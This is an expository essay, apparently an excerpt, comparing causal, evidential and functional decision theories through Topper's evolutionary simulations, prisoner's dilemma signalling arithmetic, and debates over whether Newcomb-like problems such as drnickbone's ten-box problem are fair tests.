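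*x* > (1 − *r*)*c* / ((1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*) + (1 − *r*)*c*)

The table gives all three shares for a strong and a weak signal, with Topper's payoffs:

| | *p* = 90%, *r* = 5% | *p* = 65%, *r* = 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating on the signal beats defecting above | 5.3% | 21.2% |
| Logical agents who use the signal outscore defectors above | 5.9% | 36.8% |
| Cooperating with everyone beats using the signal above | 90.5% | 70.2% |

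Logical agents cooperate based on the signal but score lower than defectors over a very narrow range of population shares when the signal is strong, and over a wide range when it is weak. At a 30% share, logical agents are exploited, averaging 4.22 to the defectors' 4.32. They could close the gap by all defecting, but that would lower their average score by 0.22.

Defectors also have an incentive to look like cooperators, and doing so would raise *r*. If *p* is 90% and logical agents make up half the population, they stay ahead as long as they mistake fewer than 30% of defectors for their own kind. Even when nearly everyone is a logical agent, those who rely on the signal fall behind if they mistake more than 45% of defectors.

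### Topper's simulated populations

Topper simulated a population of 10,000 agents of three types: FDT agents, CDT agents and Cooperators, which cooperate with everyone. Each agent gives off a signal of its type. The signal is right 90% of the time, and otherwise indicates each of the other two types equally often. In the first generation, with equal numbers of each type, FDT agents cooperate only with opponents that look like FDT agents. Their average scores, broken down by opponent, are:

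| | Against CDT | Against Cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Because FDT agents sometimes cooperate by mistake, they do slightly worse than CDT agents against the other two types, and their whole lead comes from meeting other FDT agents.

Defecting against Cooperators helps FDT agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs by Peter Danielson that differ on this point. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser and cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Another, which Danielson favours, cooperates only if its opponent's cooperation depends on its own. In Topper's first generation, agents that also cooperated with apparent Cooperators would average 5.9, against 6.2 for CDT agents. They would stay behind until Cooperators had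 fallen to about a quarter of the population.

In every generation, Topper's program paired the agents at random 100 times. It then copied 1% of them, with a bias towards high scorers, and removed 1%, with a bias towards low scorers. It also changed 0.1% to a random type to simulate mutation. FDT agents took over within the 750 generations of the first run. Topper then tried six prisoner's dilemmas with random whole-number payoffs from 1 to 1,000, and found that FDT did very well in these too.

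Weakening the signal had a larger effect. When it was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. At about 65% accuracy, FDT agents eventually took over the population.

A short calculation explains why the change comes there. An FDT agent in the simulation sees the signal before deciding. If it assigns probability π to its opponent being an FDT agent, its cooperation is matched only if the opponent is one and has also received the right signal, which has probability π*p*. It cooperates if π*pb* is greater than *c*. With Topper's payoffs, and taking into account how common FDT agents are, this requires FDT agents to make up 6.5% of the population at 90% accuracy, 47% at 65% accuracy and 62.5% at 60% accuracy.

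FDT agents start with a third of the population, so they begin by defecting at both 60% and 65% accuracy. The Cooperators die out, leaving FDT and CDT agents with about half the population each. That is enough for FDT agents to start cooperating at 65% accuracy but not at 60%. With exactly half the population, they need an accuracy of 64%.

### Mutation and the CDT majority

Topper also ran the simulation for 1,500 generations with a large initial majority of CDT agents. FDT agents still took over when there were mutations, and Topper says they began cooperating when the two groups were about equal in size. Without mutations, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Topper takes the takeover as evidence that CDT populations are vulnerable to invasion.

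This account fits a signal about 65% accurate better than the 90% signal that Topper had gone back to. With a 90% signal, FDT agents that make up a tenth of the population should cooperate from the start. They would average 4.14 to the CDT agents' 4.03, so their share should grow slowly even without mutation. In a population of 10,000, selection would add about half an FDT agent per generation, while mutation would add more than two.

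Mutation picks agents from the whole population and gives them a new type at random, so it helps whichever type is rare. FDT agents below their threshold earn as much as everyone else, so they can't reach it by outscoring other agents, but mutation can lift them past it. Mutation also keeps producing CDT agents in FDT populations, but these earn less than the agents around them as long as the FDT agents use the signal.

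### Can FDT agents do worse than CDT agents?

Topper argues that "FDT can only ever do better than CDT, never worse", because FDT agents cooperate only when cooperating has a higher expected utility than defecting. This implies that FDT agents earn at least as much as they would if they all defected, but not that they earn as much as the CDT agents in the same population.

Without a signal, FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. If 90% of the population are FDT agents and nobody can tell the types apart, FDT agents average 6.4 and CDT agents average 9.4 with the same payoffs. If the FDT agents have the 90% signal and use it, they still average 6.4, but the CDT agents' average falls to 4.3. The FDT agents barely benefit from the signal because they lose about as much by mistakenly refusing each other as they gain by refusing CDT agents.

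Topper's claim does hold in the simulated prisoner's dilemma, for reasons specific to the set-up. Agents that decide after seeing the signal, as Topper's do, never cooperate while earning less than defectors if

*r* < *p*(1 − *p*)

whatever *b* and *c* are. Topper's signal divides its errors equally between two wrong types, so *r* is half of 1 − *p*, and the inequality holds whenever the accuracy is above 50%. (With Topper's payoffs, FDT agents never cooperate at 50% or below.) If the signal had only two possible values and was equally accurate for both types, *r* would be 1 − *p* and the inequality would always fail. With 80% accuracy, for example, FDT agents would start cooperating at a 29% share but would outscore CDT agents only above 33%.

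The claim also depends on the agents choosing acts instead of policies. In the earlier population with a 30% share of logical agents and a 65% signal, Topper's agents would all defect, and everyone would get 4. Agents that chose a policy before seeing the signal would cooperate, because they would also take into account the games in which they misread a fellow agent that had recognised them. They would get 4.22, and the CDT agents would get 4.32. So the logical agents get more by choosing a policy, but doing so lets CDT agents exploit them.

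Large majorities of logical agents have a different problem. Topper notes that the simulated agents defect against anyone who looks like another type, even when all the agents follow FDT and know it. This happens because the simulation links their choices only when they receive the same signal. Topper would prefer agents that make the same choice whenever they have the same beliefs about their opponent, however they formed those beliefs.

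In a population made up entirely of FDT agents, this improvement would raise the average from 6.7 to 7, but it could also remove their protection against defectors. Suppose that 99% of agents are logical agents that choose the best policy for themselves. If they use the 90% signal, they average 6.67 and CDT agents average 4.30. They would therefore choose to cooperate with everyone, which raises their own average to 6.94 and that of the CDT agents to 9.94. The CDT agents then multiply until the logical agents' share falls to about 90.5%, where using the signal becomes worthwhile again, so defectors would never disappear. The simulated FDT agents avoided this because they kept refusing to cooperate with suspected defectors even when this was no longer in their interest.

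### Two contests with other rules

Topper ran similar contests in two other games. One was Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing both full. With 1,000 in the first box, 10,000 in the second and a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent averages 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference to the population after 200 generations. When Topper chose the sums and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three runs out of six. If the predictor is too inaccurate for the sums involved, an FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and the two earn the same.

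As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, nobody's earnings depend on anyone else's theory, so this contest can't reveal exploitation of one group by another.

In the second game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average score best. Topper mixed FDT and CDT agents with agents that guess at random. With equal numbers of all three, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was two-thirds of the resulting average. The population later settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Once the random guessers are nearly gone, the best guess under both theories is 0, and FDT keeps its advantage only because mutation keeps producing random guessers.

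The result depends heavily on how Topper modelled CDT. The simulated CDT agents predicted the average from the other two types and left out other CDT agents, because Topper saw no clear way for them to predict one another without assuming that their choices were linked. Topper admits that this makes their behaviour rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to forecast other CDT agents' guesses as it would any other fact. If CDT agents did this correctly, they and the FDT agents would all guess 20 in the first round, which would be exactly right.

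### Correlation without recognition

Signals let cooperators direct their help towards each other. Cooperators can get the same benefit without recognising anyone if they meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected this with decision theory in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). When agents meet at random, a strategy's average payoff depends on how common each type is in the population, but when meetings are correlated, it depends on how common each type is among the opponents that users of the strategy meet. These frequencies are conditional probabilities, and Skyrms argues that the right framework for them is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of EDT.

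In a prisoner's dilemma with costs and benefits as above, unconditional cooperators outscore defectors if

*b* × (cooperators' chance of meeting a cooperator − defectors' chance of meeting one) > *c*

For the cooperators' share to grow, the two chances have to differ by more than 50 percentage points with Topper's payoffs, and by more than 20 with Dai's. In the opening section's population, agents met their own type nine times in ten. The difference there was 80 points, so the cooperators' share grew.

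The rule for signals has the same form. Logical agents receive help in a fraction *xp* of their games and defectors in a fraction *xr*, so the extra benefit to logical agents is *b* × *x*(*p* − *r*). This benefit has to exceed *c* multiplied by the fraction of games in which a logical agent gives help, which is *xp* + (1 − *x*)*r*. Agents that use a signal help less often than unconditional cooperators, so a signal can work with less correlation than unconditional cooperation needs.

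A causal decision theorist can accept everything Skyrms says about which types spread and still hold that each cooperator is making a mistake, so evolution doesn't prove EDT right. If pairing in the opening section's population depends on an agent's type and not on what it does, a single cooperator that switched to defecting would keep the same partners and average 5.5 instead of 4.5. A logical decision theorist would ask whether the other cooperators would switch too.

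Economists also discuss "Kantian" players, who choose what they would want every player to choose, whereas Nash players take the others' choices as given. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma like Topper's, a Kantian who never considers what kind of opponent it faces always cooperates, just like Topper's Cooperators, which scored 3.1 in the first generation. But a logical agent defects if too few others share its theory.

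Cooperators can also end up with better partners if players can refuse to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Orbell and Dawes in which people who meant to cooperate did better with this option than in the ordinary dilemma, and under some conditions better than those who meant to defect. People tended to expect others to behave as they would themselves, so cooperators were more willing to play than defectors. The cooperators didn't seem to have picked out trustworthy partners.

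Suppose that refusing to play gives both players 5 in a game with Topper's payoffs. Half of the population are cooperators, who always play, and the rest are defectors, of whom only one in ten plays. Cooperators then average 5.8 and defectors 5.2. But the defectors who do play average 7.45, so cooperators stay ahead only while most defectors expect others to defect and therefore refuse to play.

### When a change of mind is visible

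A CDT agent in Topper's simulation can't gain by cooperating, because it gives off its signal before it chooses. It might gain if other players could detect what it was about to do. Standard game theory assumes that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same when she considers switching strategy. *Translucent Players* (2014) drops this assumption, so a player who intends to cooperate can believe that the others might act differently if she decided to defect.

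For example, suppose she thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability β, and that if she decided to defect instead, he would notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then worth β*b* − *c*, and defecting is worth β(1 − α)*b*. She should cooperate if αβ is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one half with Topper's payoffs.

Topper's FDT agents follow the same rule, with π in place of β and *p* in place of α. But the translucent player has a causal reason to cooperate, since changing her mind would cause the other player to defect. A CDT agent with her beliefs would cooperate too. CDT agents lose to FDT agents in a population like Topper's only if the signal reveals a fixed type. If it reveals a present intention early enough for the opponent to react, both kinds of agent have reason to cooperate.

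## Whether these are fair tests, and whether any theory could win them all

FDT agents came out ahead in Topper's contests, but TDT agents earned less than everyone else in drnickbone's two problems. Anyone who judges decision theories by their results therefore has to decide which problems count. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can outperform all others in every setting, and claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in *fair* problems.

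### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1 million to everyone who follows EDT is unfair, because the payment depends on the agent's theory. It would also be unfair if the money went to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payment would depend on behaviour in a different problem. Tests like these can make any rule look good, even the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, if a predictor rewards only that rule's followers.

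drnickbone described an openly discriminatory problem for comparison. Box A holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1 million in box B unless it detects that the chooser is a TDT agent. If a TDT agent and a CDT agent both take both boxes, they have done the same thing, but one leaves with $1,000 and the other with $1,001,000. In Newcomb's problem, Omega rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference matters because agents have no say in which decision procedure they run, but do have a say in which act they perform.

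### The ten-box problem under this definition

In the ten-box problem, TDT agents are equally likely to pick each box, so the prize is in box 1. Anyone who takes that box gets $1 million, including a TDT agent that happens to pick it, and anyone who takes another box gets nothing. Omega never looks at the chooser's algorithm and, unlike in Newcomb's problem, doesn't predict what the chooser will do.

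But the prize depends on a TDT agent's choice and not on a rival's. Cooper and colleagues define an agent's "dependants" as the parts of the environment that, as far as the agent can tell, depend on its policy. In the ten-box problem, Omega's simulated agent is a dependant of a TDT chooser but not of a CDT chooser. By this standard, the two choosers face different decision problems even though their boxes are identical.

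Some commenters on drnickbone's post saw this as hidden discrimination. One imagined a program called TDT-prime that reasons exactly as TDT does but that Omega doesn't count as TDT. In Problem 1, the commenter argued, TDT-prime would take both boxes and win. Someone replied that Omega's view of TDT-prime doesn't matter, because if TDT-prime regards its own choice as linked to the simulated agent's, it will take one box, just as a TDT agent does.

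Others thought the problems were as fair as Newcomb's. Causal decision theorists have long complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and the usual reply is that it rewards a choice anybody can make. A CDT agent holding the prize from box 1 can give the same reply. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation only when there is separate evidence that the winning theory is bad. There is such evidence against the alphabet rule, which gives bad answers to nearly every other problem. They believe there is such evidence against CDT too, but a causal decision theorist won't accept it, since much of it comes from problems like Newcomb's.

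The ten-box problem still differs from Newcomb's problem in that swapping the names "TDT" and "CDT" throughout its rules produces a new problem, in which CDT agents lose. The same swap changes nothing in Newcomb's problem, because Omega simulates whoever is choosing. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a CDT agent, may win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a game that uses a copy of Carl, but they don't know of a principled way to construct such counterparts in general.

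The counterparts of drnickbone's problems are easy to construct, but there is more than one way to use them. Suppose that Omega tells everyone which theory it simulated:

| | TDT agent earns | CDT agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, Omega simulates TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 1, Omega simulates CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten boxes, Omega simulates TDT | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten boxes, Omega simulates CDT | $1,000,000 | At most $100,000 |

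(In the last row, CDT has no stable choice, because the agent always prefers the box that it is least likely to take. However it settles the matter, it can't win more than 10% of the time. The TDT agent's figure assumes that it can work out what the CDT agent does.)

If each agent faces only the version that uses its own theory, TDT agents do far better than CDT agents in Problem 1 and at least as well with ten boxes. If each agent faces both versions equally often, TDT agents still do at least as well with ten boxes, but in Problem 1 CDT agents average $501,000 and TDT agents $500,500. So even when both theories are treated alike, the winner of Problem 1 depends on which versions each agent faces.

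TDT agents can also lose when Omega names no theory and samples whatever agents it expects to exist, if nearly all of those agents follow TDT. drnickbone thought it would be a stretch to call this version unfair to TDT. A critic replied that if we assume TDT will be common, the description identifies TDT as surely as naming it would. That is true, but the rule doesn't penalise TDT for how it reasons. If another theory became equally common, its followers would lose instead. So a theory might lose this contest because it had done well elsewhere and spread.

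### A matching problem for every theory

A commenter on drnickbone's post noticed that any theory X has a matching ten-box problem, in which Omega simulates X instead of TDT. The commenter wondered whether this proved that no decision theory could be best.

Skalse, whose two-box version needs no simulation, considers whether one can dismiss such problems as unfair. A better choice is available and other agents make it, so the problems aren't impossible to win. Joyce defends CDT in Newcomb's problem by arguing that the other agents are richer because they had better options. Followers of the losing theory can't use that defence in Skalse's problem, because the boxes hold the same sums for everyone and each act has the same causal consequences whoever performs it.

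Changing the theory helps only temporarily. Suppose someone adds a clause to X requiring its followers to take the winning box in X's matching problem. This creates a new theory, X+, and Skalse's recipe produces a matching problem for X+ too.

The losing theory's best defence may be that its followers and their rivals don't face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways two agents' situations can be the same. They are *physically equivalent* if the possible states, acts, consequences and utilities are the same, and *experientially equivalent* if the agents have observed the same things. They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents also assign the same probability to every proposition. In X's matching problem, followers of X and of a rival theory are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theory they follow, they draw different conclusions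 from their own acts about what is in the boxes, so their situations aren't epistemically equivalent.

If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, X's loss to its rival no longer counts, because the two haven't taken the same test, but many comparisons in Newcomb's problem become invalid too. An EDT agent that knows its theory can predict that it will take one box and infer that the opaque box is full, while a CDT agent can infer that it is empty. By this standard, the EDT agent's million would not be evidence that EDT is better, so defenders of logical theories would lose one of their favourite examples as well as the examples that count most against them.

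The matching argument has a formal version for programs that, like FairBot, decide by searching for proofs. For any such program, there is a problem that gives the second-best outcome to every agent that does what the program does, and the best outcome to every agent that does something else. The problem is provably fair in the strict sense that any two agents that perform the same act get the same outcome. So no program of this kind gets the best available outcome in every fair problem.

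*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that a weaker kind of optimality is possible. It considers a version of UDT that looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to the best outcome, then to the second best, and so on. In any provably fair problem, this version of UDT does at least as well as a given proof-based rival if its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival will do and get.

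The program can't meet that condition in its own matching problem. If it could prove that the rival's act led to the best outcome, it would perform that act, which would then lead only to the second best. Adding the missing facts to its axioms lets it win the original problem, but also makes it a different program with a different matching problem.

On this account, the rival wins because it can prove something that the UDT program can't. This explanation doesn't apply to an idealised TDT agent in the ten-box problem. That agent knows as well as its rivals do where the prize is, but it can't act on this knowledge without moving the prize.

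The matching argument shows that every theory loses to some rival in some problem where payoffs depend only on acts. The rival may be different each time, and may be a program that does badly in every other problem. One theory could still be best in a narrower class that excludes matching problems, if someone could define that class without just listing the problems the theory wins.

### Two CliqueBots

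A commenter on orthonormal's three-player game argued separately that no strategy wins in every population. Suppose there are two populations, each made up of a different version of CliqueBot, and the two versions don't recognise each other. A newcomer does badly in either population unless it is an exact copy of the residents. No program can be an exact copy of both versions, so none does well in both populations.

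This doesn't show that every theory must lose a fair test, because CliqueBots respond to an opponent's code, not its behaviour. orthonormal accepted that a strategy can sometimes do no better against such opponents than fight at even odds. One strategy might still be best among players that respond only to behaviour.

The same commenter described a population against which no strategy is best. Each member draws a random number and cooperates only if the opponent's code contains a larger one. If the number is how many coin tosses it takes to get heads, members cooperate 99.8% of the time with a program that always defects and whose code contains a 10. That program averages about 5.99 with Dai's payoffs. One with an 11 does slightly better, and so on without end. But none of them can average 6, so a designer who settles for 10 loses less than a hundredth of a point.

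### Attempts to define a fair class

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends restricting the contest to fair problems, in which predictors respond only to what agents do and agents know the set-up. It argues that every unfair problem has a mirror image. For every predictor that gives $1 million only to CDT agents, one can imagine another that gives it only to FDT agents. If both are included and count equally, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the final score.

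This works for open discrimination, but Problem 1 and its counterpart don't cancel out. When Omega simulates a CDT agent, it leaves box B empty, so TDT agents can't offset the CDT agents' advantage in Problem 1. Across the two problems, CDT agents finish $500 ahead on average. That is far less than the $999,000 by which FDT agents beat CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but it means symmetry alone doesn't justify leaving Problem 1 out.

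The post also excludes problems in which predictors deceive simulated agents, and its author explains why in a reply to a commenter. In one such case, a small Newcomb's problem has sums of $1 and $1,000, and a second predictor pays $1 billion to agents who would take both boxes in it. An FDT agent that might be in the second predictor's simulation should take both boxes unless the second predictor is less than about a millionth as likely as the first. So nobody can work out what FDT recommends in the small problem without knowing which other problems might depend on the same choice, and how likely they are.

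Another commenter on the post objected that Newcomb's problem is unfair by a different reasonable definition, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act, if "most useful" means having the best causal effects.

The informal definition may also be too narrow. PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that would defect against DefectBot, so a player's payoff against PrudentBot depends on how it would behave in another game. The definition counts only behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", so taken literally it would make this prisoner's dilemma unfair. One proposed definition therefore lets agents respond to each other's behaviour in other problems, as long as those problems are also fair.

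Without that restriction, a program could discriminate indirectly. Suppose BlueEyedBot cooperates only with blue-eyed agents, and MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates only with agents that cooperate with BlueEyedBot. MetaBlueEyedBot never checks anyone's eyes, but brown-eyed agents have no reason to cooperate with BlueEyedBot, so they do worse against both programs. The definition's proposer wasn't sure that it ruled out MetaBlueEyedBot.

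### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent does worse because it has more computing power than the predictor. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn whether the opaque box is full. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

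orthonormal models two versions of this contest in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts will earn $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds one. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do. One of them uses PA and can search for as long as it likes. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove PA's theorems to be true, but it considers only proofs up to a certain length.

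Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and Omega uses PA.

1. The agent's search is finite, so PA can follow it step by step and prove what the agent does.
2. ZFC can prove this, and it can also prove that PA makes no mistakes. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box exactly when Omega predicts that it will.
3. It finds a proof that taking one box earns $1,000,000, and no proof that either act earns $1,001,000. It takes one box, and the box is full.

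Now suppose that the agent uses PA and Omega uses ZFC.

1. Omega's search is now the finite one, so the agent can follow it and find out what Omega predicted.
2. If Omega predicted one box, the agent can prove that taking both earns $1,001,000, so it takes both. If Omega predicted both, the best the agent can prove is that taking both earns $1,000, so it takes both again.
3. ZFC has a short proof of all this. Omega finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

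A commenter on the post suggested that taking both boxes might be right in the second version, because the agent can't prove from its own axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box earns nothing, but can't prove that it earns $1 million.

People disagree about whether this problem is fair. Omega never rewards or punishes a theory by name. But it can foresee a choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough for it to analyse, so how the agent decides affects what it gets. This is true of many predictors. If Omega fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will take one box, two agents might both take one box and get different sums, because Omega could find the proof for only one of them. Newcomb's problem with such a predictor therefore isn't fair in the strict sense, which requires that the same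 act always have the same outcome.

One way to defend the problem as fair is to suppose that it is repeated many times and that both sides know what happened in every earlier round. A predictor that learns from experience would eventually expect one box from any agent that kept taking one box, whatever its source code. Only the agent's policy would then matter. Others think the problem is worth solving whether or not anyone can fit it into a formal class, because it resembles bargaining, as when a human demands $9 of the $10 and a superintelligence settles for $1.

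### Fair problems and likely problems

A commenter on drnickbone's post thought it more important to find out which problems agents will really face than to separate fair problems from unfair ones. Nobody knows yet which problems those will be, so the commenter favoured letting agents continue to reason about decision theory over building a fixed theory into them now.

Whether TDT or CDT agents do better depends on how often each kind of problem comes up. Suppose agents face a mix of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, and drnickbone's Problem 1. TDT agents get $1 million every time, while CDT agents get $1,001,000 in Problem 1 and $1,000 in Newcomb's. CDT agents do better only if more than 99.9% of the problems are Problem 1. If the ten-box problem replaces Problem 1, CDT agents do better once it makes up more than about 53% of the total.

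An agent could do better than either by first working out which problem it faces. It would take one box in Newcomb's problem and box 1 in the ten-box problem, and get $1 million each time. But this strategy is also a decision theory, so it has a matching problem too, in which Omega simulates its followers instead of TDT agents. They would be safe as long as Omega kept simulating TDT, but Omega might target them next if they were common.

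*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that the realistic problems favour FDT, because people often help only those they expect to keep their word. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver expects payment on reaching town. A CDT agent wouldn't pay once it was safe, so a driver who can tell this leaves the agent behind. A commenter objected that FDT might not pay a human driver either, because the driver judges by facial expressions and similar clues, which may correlate with the passenger's decision but don't come from running the same procedure.

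### Whether winnings show who chose well

Schwarz doubts that any of these contests can identify the right theory, because the results depend on how one measures success. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he distinguishes how well agents do when they face the same choice from how well they do over a lifetime, which also depends on which choices they face.

In a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will do $1 million of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, so she always runs it on them, and each loses $1,000. FDT agents refuse. If she wrongly expects 0.09% of them to pay, they lose $900 on average, which is $100 less than the others. But the few FDT agents who receive a demand lose $1 million each, while a CDT agent who receives one loses $1,000.

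Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. By this measure, the CDT agent does better when the demand arrives and in the ten-box problem, where the prize is already in box 1. Taking both boxes also does better in Newcomb's problem, because the measure holds the contents of the box fixed, as CDT does. Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his own test is the right one.

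Schwarz has a similar complaint about fairness. An evidential decision theorist can take "the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour" to mean that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, in which case EDT often beats FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't affect. FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" means roughly what FDT takes it to mean, and Schwarz thinks that even then FDT wouldn't win every fair problem.

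One of his examples has the same structure as Problem 1. An agent is deciding whether to have children, which it knows would make its life miserable. It values existing, even miserably, and it believes its father followed FDT and faced the same choice. An FDT agent has children, because if FDT recommended against having them, the agent would probably never have been born. A CDT agent with the same kind of father takes its existence as given, has no children and lives happily. The father corresponds to the simulated TDT agent, existence to the million in box B, and a happy life to the $1,000 in box A.

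A commenter replied that the example leads to an infinite regress, because the father must have had an FDT father too, and so on. The commenter assumed that each generation was certain to choose as the last one did. Schwarz answered that he had meant the connection to be only probable, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

Schwarz would design a successful agent by changing its desires rather than its decision theory. A CDT agent that cares enough about its twin's prison sentence will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one that is proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises in a world like ours. But caring about others doesn't prevent exploitation by selfish strangers. With Dai's payoffs, a CDT agent that cares enough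 about its opponent to cooperate gets 0 against a selfish defector, who gets 6.
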